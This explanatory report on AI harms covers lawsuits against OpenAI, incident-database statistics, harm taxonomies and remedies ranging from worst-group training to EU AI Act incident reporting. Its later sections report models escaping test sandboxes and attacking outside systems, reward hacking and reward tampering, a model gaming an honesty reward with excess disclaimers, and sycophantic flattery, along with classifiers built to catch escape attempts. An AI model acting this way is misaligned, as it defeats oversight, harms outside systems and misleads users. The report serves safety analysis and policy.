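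On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states say that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. A charge of deception depends more on what OpenAI told the public than on whether it intended to hurt anyone.

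The states suing OpenAI call the harms foreseeable, and Idaho's complaint describes the company's behavior as "reckless," according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite warnings from whistleblowers and safety features that users can easily get around. The states also mention the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa's suit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

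OpenAI and the states explain flattery by its models in ways that imply different degrees of fault. OpenAI says that GPT-4o's flattery was an unintended effect of training changes and that releasing the model was a mistake, which describes something like negligence. The states present the flattery of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. If they can prove this, they will have shown that OpenAI intended the dependency, even if it did not intend the injuries that followed.

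OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect," according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company." OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections in August, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

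## How often is each kind of harm recorded?

A lawsuit deals with one company or event, so it can't show which kinds of harm are common. To find out, researchers usually start with the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of harms and near misses involving AI. It opened in November 2020 and relies mostly on press reports, which the public and subject experts submit.

### Six ways that AI causes harm

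Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the database to work out how harm comes about. CSET's researchers had already examined more than 200 incidents with a method that Hoffmann and Frase set out in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023). For each incident, they traced the chain of events from the system's deployment to the harm, and they required a direct link between the harm and what the system did. Hoffmann looked for patterns that recurred in these chains and found six:

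| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | | |
| Harm by design | A developer builds the system to do harm | "Nudify" apps make fake nude pictures of real people |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system whose developer did not intend it | Users of the forum 4chan made hateful recordings in celebrities' voices |
| Attack on an AI system | Someone attacks the system itself | Users wrote prompts that got around ChatGPT's safeguards |
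| **Unintentional** | | |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | Software in Arkansas miscalculated home-care hours for over 19% of the people in a program |
| Failure of human oversight | People who should catch the system's mistakes do not | Reviewers accepted many of a flawed program's accusations of cheating on an English test |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does not suit its setting | Starbucks' scheduling software gave workers unpredictable hours |

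Oversight can fail badly, as it did with the English test. The testing organization ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sat the test for someone else, and the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before ETS invalidated a test. They still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government canceled thousands of visas as a result.

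Hoffmann tried the six categories on 200 incidents chosen at random, because the incidents used to develop them were not a random sample and the database had grown by more than half since CSET began the work in 2023. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200, more than any other mechanism, and Hoffmann concluded that most of the incidents were unintentional.

In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse. Somebody meant harm in every case, but it was unclear whether the developer did. For example, a news story about a fake nude picture may not name the program that made it, which could be an app built for the purpose or an ordinary image generator. Both cases would count as misuse in Stanford's table, but a ban on nudify apps would stop only the first.

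CSET and Stanford's course would also count attacks differently. CSET classifies them as intentional because the attacker means harm, while the course classifies the attack using stickers on a stop sign as an accident. This makes little difference to the totals so far because most attacks in the database are experiments that hurt nobody.

Subtracting the 89 failures from 200 doesn't give the number of deliberate harms, because an incident can have several causes. The arrest at Kenwood High School, for example, involved both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight. People also attack AI systems to misuse them, as when criminals get around a chatbot's safeguards to write malicious software.

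Hoffmann also assumed that harm was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. Outsiders seldom know what a company expected when it released a product. The unintentional half of the table therefore includes harm caused by negligence and recklessness, and may include some harm that a company wanted.

### When the system works as designed

Integration harm is the hardest of the six to recognize, because nothing has broken and nobody has attacked or misused the system.

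Starbucks' software predicted how busy each store would be and assigned shifts to match. This put the company's costs ahead of its workers' need for stable schedules. Their shifts kept changing, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely, so they could not plan their lives or count on a steady income. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause them hardship.

In 2016, the Chicago police introduced ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire. According to a 2024 evaluation that Hoffmann cites, the system led to about 70 dispatches a day over the next six years, twice as many as in the period before. Officers took longer to set out for 911 calls, arrived later and were less likely to arrest anyone.

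A gap between the real-world task and the formal model may explain the Starbucks case, depending on what the task was. If it was to run a workplace that also suited the staff, the formal model left out predictable hours. We can test this explanation, because if it is right, a rule fixing shifts two weeks ahead should have prevented much of the hardship. If the task was only to cut labor costs, the software did what its owner wanted and there was no gap, though the workers suffered just as much. Raji and Dobbe's point about power applies here, since the company chose the objective and its workers lived with the results.

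The gap between the real-world task and the formal model explains what happened in Chicago only if the formal model includes more than the detector. Fewer false alarms would have helped, but even a detector that was always right would have sent officers to shootings when they might have been answering other calls. The police department needed to account for officers' time in its plan for using the alerts, and training the detector on more recordings of gunfire would not have done that.

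*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) appears to give the gap explanation much broader support. It examined 214 incidents and found a mismatch between the AI system's traits and the task in about 83% of them. For instance, a system might be imaginative when the task called for something else. But the researchers checked many traits and found as many as ten mismatches in a single incident, so they might also have found mismatches in systems that work well.

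### Described risks and actual events

The MIT AI Risk Repository counts risks that people have written about, whether or not the harm has occurred. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 descriptions of risks from 74 documents and could code 1,480 of them by cause. They classified 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. Most of the rest did not make the intent clear.

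This even split reflects how often documents describe deliberate and accidental harm, not how often each happens. A risk that has never happened can count ten times if ten documents describe it, more than a daily harm that only one document describes. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not capture how likely or severe a risk is.

Fraud makes up a much larger share of recorded incidents than of described risks. An earlier version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) put 5% of described risks in the category of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, which applies the same scheme to events, puts 193 of 988 incidents there, or about 20%. Risks that arise before a system's release make up 13% of the descriptions but only about 2% of the incidents, perhaps because journalists seldom hear about a system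 before people use it.

The repository also defines "intentional" unusually broadly. The term covers any risk that results from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal," even if nobody wanted the harm. Hoffmann treats the Starbucks case as unintentional, but under the repository's definition it could count as intentional if Starbucks had expected its software to disrupt workers' lives and used it anyway to save money.

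### Has generative AI made harm more deliberate?

The AI Incident Database's page lists 416 of its 988 incidents, or 42%, as intentional. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which has since classified a larger set, puts the share at about half and reports that it rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Over the same period, fraud and manipulation made up a growing share of incidents, while failures caused by a lack of capability or robustness made up a shrinking share.

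Generative AI is probably a major reason. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, after a sharp increase since 2022. Deepfake video generators are the most common type of system in the whole database.

The figures are approximate because a language model classified the incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but still advises treating the trends as indicative. The result differs from Hoffmann's finding that most incidents were unintentional. The difference may come partly from MIT's broader definition of intent, CSET's practice of giving the benefit of the doubt, and the deepfake incidents added to the database since CSET drew its sample.

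More recent additions to the database show a similar mix. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 into ten groups. The two largest were scams and impersonation (27 incidents) and political influence operations (25). Another 12 incidents involved sexual images or abuse. Most of the harm in these three groups was deliberate, and together they made up 43% of the total. Errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records accounted for 19 incidents, and robots, vehicles and other physical systems for 18.

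But these numbers partly reflect where Atherton looked. After reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases that foreign outlets had missed. As a result, 14 of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The number of accidents can grow even when the deliberate share of incidents rises. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Suppose the deliberate share had risen from 45% to 60% over those years. The number of other incidents would still have grown from 82 to 145.

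Both kinds of harm seem to have grown among children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found a sharp rise in malicious use, especially from 2023 to 2025. Yet the most prominent problem in the later years was people introducing AI into settings where it violated expectations about safety, age-appropriateness, supervision or consent. This is close to integration harm, and much of it may have happened without anyone intending to hurt a child.

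### What is one incident?

In March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents, an average of about four reports per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The two counts are easy to confuse. Slattery and colleagues wrote earlier that the database contained over 3,000 cases of harm or near harm, but Hoffmann later put the number of incidents at just over 1,200. The higher figure was probably a count of reports.

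Incidents also differ in size, but the AI Incident Database counts each one once. By mid-November 2026, it had reached number 1828. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam whose organizers allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Incident 1825 involved a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan without injuring anyone.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a much larger collection. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,300 entries in late November 2026, up from about 18,100 in early October. Software finds these events in the news and classifies them. The total includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so. Among the hazards are a Greek company's plan to open a defense subsidiary and a London protest against advanced AI, which the software assigned to the real estate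 industry. The total therefore can't be compared directly with the AI Incident Database's.

### Why counts are not rates

All these collections miss harm that nobody reports, and they probably miss some kinds more than others. Hoffmann expects the press to favor dramatic misuse over less dramatic problems such as integration harm. Scam victims usually discover that their money is gone, even if some are too embarrassed to tell anyone, but a patient whom a biased program has ranked too low may never find out. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered racial bias in health-care software only because they had unusual access to its data. Some harm, such as the gradual effect of AI companions on people's relationships, never occurs as a single event.

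*From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of who takes responsibility after AI causes harm, also found that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. It therefore compared similar incidents that did and did not lead to a response, because such comparisons can be informative even when the totals are unreliable.

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how risky AI is without a count of how often people use it. If incidents double while use quadruples, each use has become half as risky on average. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, found that use is growing substantially faster than incidents. This is some evidence that the average risk has fallen, but it rests on three yearly figures. The paper's incident index also mixes actual harm with attempts that companies blocked and allegations in lawsuits. Companies also have reason to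 keep their own failures quiet.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records involving AI agents. In 336 of them, an agent built on generative AI took some action, and 81 of those cases (24%) involved actual harm. Like any percentage taken from a collection of incidents, this is a share of recorded cases, not the chance that an agent will do harm. The registry includes many demonstrations by researchers, who usually show that an attack is possible without hurting anyone, and it leaves out the many occasions when an agent did its work and nobody had a reason to write about it.

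## What prevents each kind of harm?

The right remedy depends on the cause of the harm, so counting incidents isn't enough to work out how to prevent the next one. Hoffmann notes that security measures can reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about integration harm. Performance standards and testing can reduce AI failures but won't make up for weak human oversight.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

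Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to tidy a shared drive, and the agent deletes 4,000 client records. At first the employer knows only that the records are gone and who gave the instruction.

If the employee wanted to delete duplicates and old drafts, the harm is an accident. An employer that mistakes it for sabotage will dismiss an innocent person and keep the agent, which may delete more records when a colleague writes another vague request. Tests by Jones and colleagues suggest that this danger is real, since wordings that led one agent to do harm often had the same effect on other agents.

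Or perhaps the employee was about to join a competitor and told the agent exactly which records to delete, which is misuse. If the employer mistakes this for an accident, it will report a fault to the developer, who may retrain the agent to be more reluctant to delete files. But the agent followed its instructions correctly. Retraining would make it less useful to everyone with a good reason to delete something, and the employee would still have a password and could delete the remaining records by hand.

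A record of the request would probably show which story is true, so employers have good reason to keep one. A backup would have limited the loss in either case.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a real example of the first kind of misdiagnosis. A criminal investigation could not have fixed the OpenAI test that the model had escaped from.

### Repairing a wrong target

Fixing the health-care software that used cost to measure medical need is still one of the clearest successes. Giving it a better target removed 84% of the measured bias.

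More recent evidence comes from training AI agents in environments, which are simulated tasks where the agents earn rewards. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs.

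To find out what such faults do, the company trained a model on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, and it would also tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several released models. This is good evidence that faulty targets can cause harmful conduct far beyond the tasks that contain them. It is weaker evidence of how much the repairs helped, because ordinary training would contain a smaller proportion of these faults than the experiment did.

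Any new measure is also a proxy, which a model can learn to game. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training partly because a model kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Automatic checks also depend on the people who review their warnings. Reviewers dismissed some warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use too long.

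The people a system affects can often spot what its designers left out. Starbucks workers could have explained that they needed to know their shifts in advance. The company could then have made two weeks' notice a fixed rule that the software could not break to lower costs. The case for consultation rests more on examples like this than on measurements, and a company can also consult its workers and still change nothing.

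Designers can't list every side effect, but they can restrict what a system can touch. A robot in a room without vases won't break one, though it may still damage whatever else is there.

### Testing where people will use the system

A hospital that tested the collapsed-lung program on its own untreated patients would probably have found it much less accurate than its overall score suggested. Testing a program where it will be used is the most direct remedy for a difference between the training data and the world, but it takes many cases. If the program misses none of 30 untreated collapsed lungs, the hospital can be 95% confident only that its miss rate for such cases is below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without a miss, and a small hospital might wait years for them. The hospital would also have to repeat the test whenever the manufacturer retrained the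 program.

A program can also abstain, passing a case to a person when its confidence is low. Suppose it is wrong about 50 of 1,000 X-rays, and 40 of those mistakes are among the 200 X-rays it is least confident about. If a radiologist reads those 200, the program makes only 10 mistakes on the other 800, and its error rate falls from 5% to 1.25%. The drawback is that the radiologist still has to read a fifth of the X-rays.

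Abstaining works only if the program tends to be less confident when it is wrong. HuatuoGPT missed collapsed lungs without indicating any uncertainty, so a rule to abstain when uncertain would not have sent those patients to a radiologist.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes the average error, which mostly reflects the largest group, as in the earlier example with groups of 95% and 5%. Worst-group training changes the objective. Let θ be the program's settings, p_g group g's share of the data, and L_g(θ) the program's average loss (a measure of error) on that group.

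Ordinary training: choose θ to minimize the sum of p_g × L_g(θ) over all groups.

Worst-group training: choose θ to minimize the largest L_g(θ).

Suppose training could produce any of three programs, and the larger group makes up 95% of the data:

| Program | Larger group's error | Smaller group's error | Average error | Largest group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 3.4% | 30% |
| B | 4% | 12% | 4.4% | 12% |
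| C | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Ordinary training selects program A, and worst-group training selects program C. Among 10,000 people, C makes 105 fewer errors than A in the smaller group but 665 more in the larger one. Program B makes 90 fewer errors than A in the smaller group and only 190 more in the larger one. Switching from B to C would therefore prevent 15 errors in the smaller group and add 475 in the larger one. Worst-group training still selects C because its formula depends only on the results for the group that fares worst, with no limit on added errors for everyone else. If the errors are missed cancers, the developer should probably prefer B.

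Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed how to do this with large neural networks. Their method gives each group a weight. At every training step, it raises the weights of groups with high losses, so that mistakes on those groups change the network more.

In one test, a program had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers had placed most waterbirds on a water background and most landbirds on land, so a program could do well by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The other tests involved identifying hair color in celebrity photographs, where blond men were rare, and identifying the logical relation between two sentences.

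At first the method often made little difference. On the celebrity pictures, accuracy for the worst group was 41.1% with either objective. The networks were so large that they could fit almost every training example, which left the loss near zero for every group and the new objective with nothing to improve. Yet they still failed on new pictures from the rare groups. The researchers then stopped the networks from fitting the training data so closely, either by penalizing large settings or by ending training early. With these changes, Sagawa and colleagues got much better results:

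| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, worst-group training | Average, ordinary training | Average, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Hair color | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Accuracy for the worst group rose by 11 to 41 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. A simpler method, showing the program each group equally often, did nearly as well on birds but failed on sentence pairs, where the worst group's accuracy was 64.8%.

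Later work found that results depend heavily on how developers define the groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that some ways of dividing the data helped the worst-off group, while others left it worse off than ordinary training did. The makeup of a group can also change. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of bird species within the rare group, worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that if a group's labels contain many mistakes, its loss stays high unless the program memorizes the wrong labels.

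Newer methods can require fewer resources. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) examines retraining only the last layer of a network. The way the data was balanced greatly affected accuracy on the worst-performing group but hardly changed average accuracy, so a developer who watched only the average could not have told which way worked. *ProME* (2026) is designed to work without a group label for every training example, though it still balances the groups when fitting the last layer.

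Worst-group training can't protect a group that nobody has thought to define. A radiologist had to look through the network's mistakes before Oakden-Rayner's team learned that chest drains mattered. Worst-group training also doesn't fix a wrong target, since a hiring program can predict prejudiced ratings equally accurately for men and women.

### Keeping an agent within its limits

Before the incidents of 2026, Anthropic relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, so one error was enough for its models to reach real companies. It now asks its testing partners to use several layers.

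The outermost safeguard is isolation that someone has verified. Partners should check before every evaluation that the agent has no route to the internet. They should also have the model try to escape in advance, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Isolation can still fail, as it did when OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw, and it isn't an option for agents that need internet access to do their job, such as booking flights.

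Every prompt should also state what the agent may and may not do. This worked well for Opus 4.7 in the reruns, but the effect on Mythos 5 soon faded.

Limits on an agent's permissions apply whatever the agent remembers or believes. If an agent can move files to a recoverable folder but can't erase them, it can misread an instruction to "clean up" without doing lasting damage. It can still do harm with the permissions it has, such as by emailing a confidential file to the wrong person.

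The replays of the research model showed that an agent's own judgment can be a poor safeguard, so something outside the agent should stop it when the evidence contradicts its instructions. Anthropic has built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it is carried out, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution, because agents often try other approaches when the intended one doesn't work. So far the evidence for these measures comes mostly from reruns and simulations, not from a fall in the number of incidents.

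### Blocking misuse

Developers can limit who uses a powerful system and what it will do for them. Anthropic's publicly released models run with classifiers that block prohibited hacking, while selected testers and partners receive versions with weaker safeguards. These limits make it harder for strangers to use the models for attacks, but they do not prevent accidents. The incidents of 2026 all happened during tests by trusted people.

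Refusals have the weaknesses that Saebo and colleagues measured: they hinder honest users, and an attacker can switch to an open-weight model.

Neither remedy helps if a developer builds a system to do harm. Hoffmann suggests prohibition where society considers the harm unacceptable. On December 2, 2026, the European Union began to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because they lack adequate safeguards, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the developer wanted the material. The ban is only days old, so nobody can measure its effect yet.

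### Documentation and impact assessments

Documentation helps people diagnose a harm and sometimes prevents it. A note that most of the patients with collapsed lungs in the test set had a chest drain would have warned a hospital not to rely on the overall score. People doing an impact assessment ask in advance who might be hurt and how. At Kenwood High School, they might have asked what would happen if a principal saw an alert but not its cancellation.

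Such documents work only if someone with authority acts on them, and OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and it requires public bodies and some companies to assess how such systems affect people's rights. But in July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed these requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) set out the new dates:

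| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the Act, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Main requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education |
| August 2, 2028 | Main requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices |
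| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

### Who must report a serious incident?

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The latest date depends on the incident, counting from when the provider learns of it:

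| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and take corrective action, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. Otherwise, a company that immediately retrained its system might destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the organization using the system takes over the provider's duties if it can't reach the provider, for instance because it gets no answer within 24 hours. Authorities have seven days to respond to a report.

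Some providers report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. They include many companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model.

Sources disagree about whether the duty to report incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act has begun. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives August 2, 2026 as the start, while the law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the high-risk duties that the Omnibus would postpone. The earlier date looks formally right, because the final text from the Council of the EU postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is not in them. But the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027, because the postponed sections contain the rules that define a high-risk system. The Act also generally exempts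 high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company whose hiring program discriminates against women today therefore probably has no duty to report it under Article 73.

*AI Act* (2025), the European Commission's notice accompanying its draft guidance on Article 73, lists early detection of risks and quick action among the aims of reporting, but those benefits are at least a year away for most high-risk systems.

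Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required a report about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face but may not require one for future incidents. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

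Article 82 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires authorities to order corrective measures if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This could help with some integration harm, but authorities can act only on harm they know about.

### Can developers build safety into a trained model?

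In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defenses against misuse belong outside the trained model, because whether an ability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. In their example, a criminal collects personal details from social media, picks a target, has a language model write a persuasive email, and later exploits the stolen password. Only the criminal's software connects these steps, so the model receives just a request for an email, which could equally have come from a marketing department.

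A developer could give the model more information about its users so that it could infer their intent, but this would create new risks, such as leaks of personal data. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a program wrote it. They also want defenders to have powerful AI, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. They credit safety training with reducing harmful and biased answers, and think it can deter casual offenders.

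The evidence on refusals supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since even the best models could not reliably separate helpful requests from dangerous ones. Their case is weaker when they extend it to systems that act against everyone's wishes. They expect a system that takes commands too literally to fail in less important settings long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. But in 2026, Anthropic's models damaged real systems during tests, so failures in those less important settings can also cause harm.

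Mythos 5 did not lack context either, since it had ample evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic's experiment with the 80 faulty environments also shows that training matters, and the company's newer models tried less often to leave their sandboxes during ordinary work.

Outside defenses still did much to limit the harm, because the software repository soon removed Mythos 5's malicious package. But some systems had already installed it, and a more capable model might get past defenses that stop today's models. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right. Much of the disagreement is about whether outside defenses can improve as fast as the systems they have to contain.

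The dispute is easier to settle for integration harm. No amount of safety training will give a Starbucks worker a predictable schedule if cutting labor costs is the only goal the company sets for its software.
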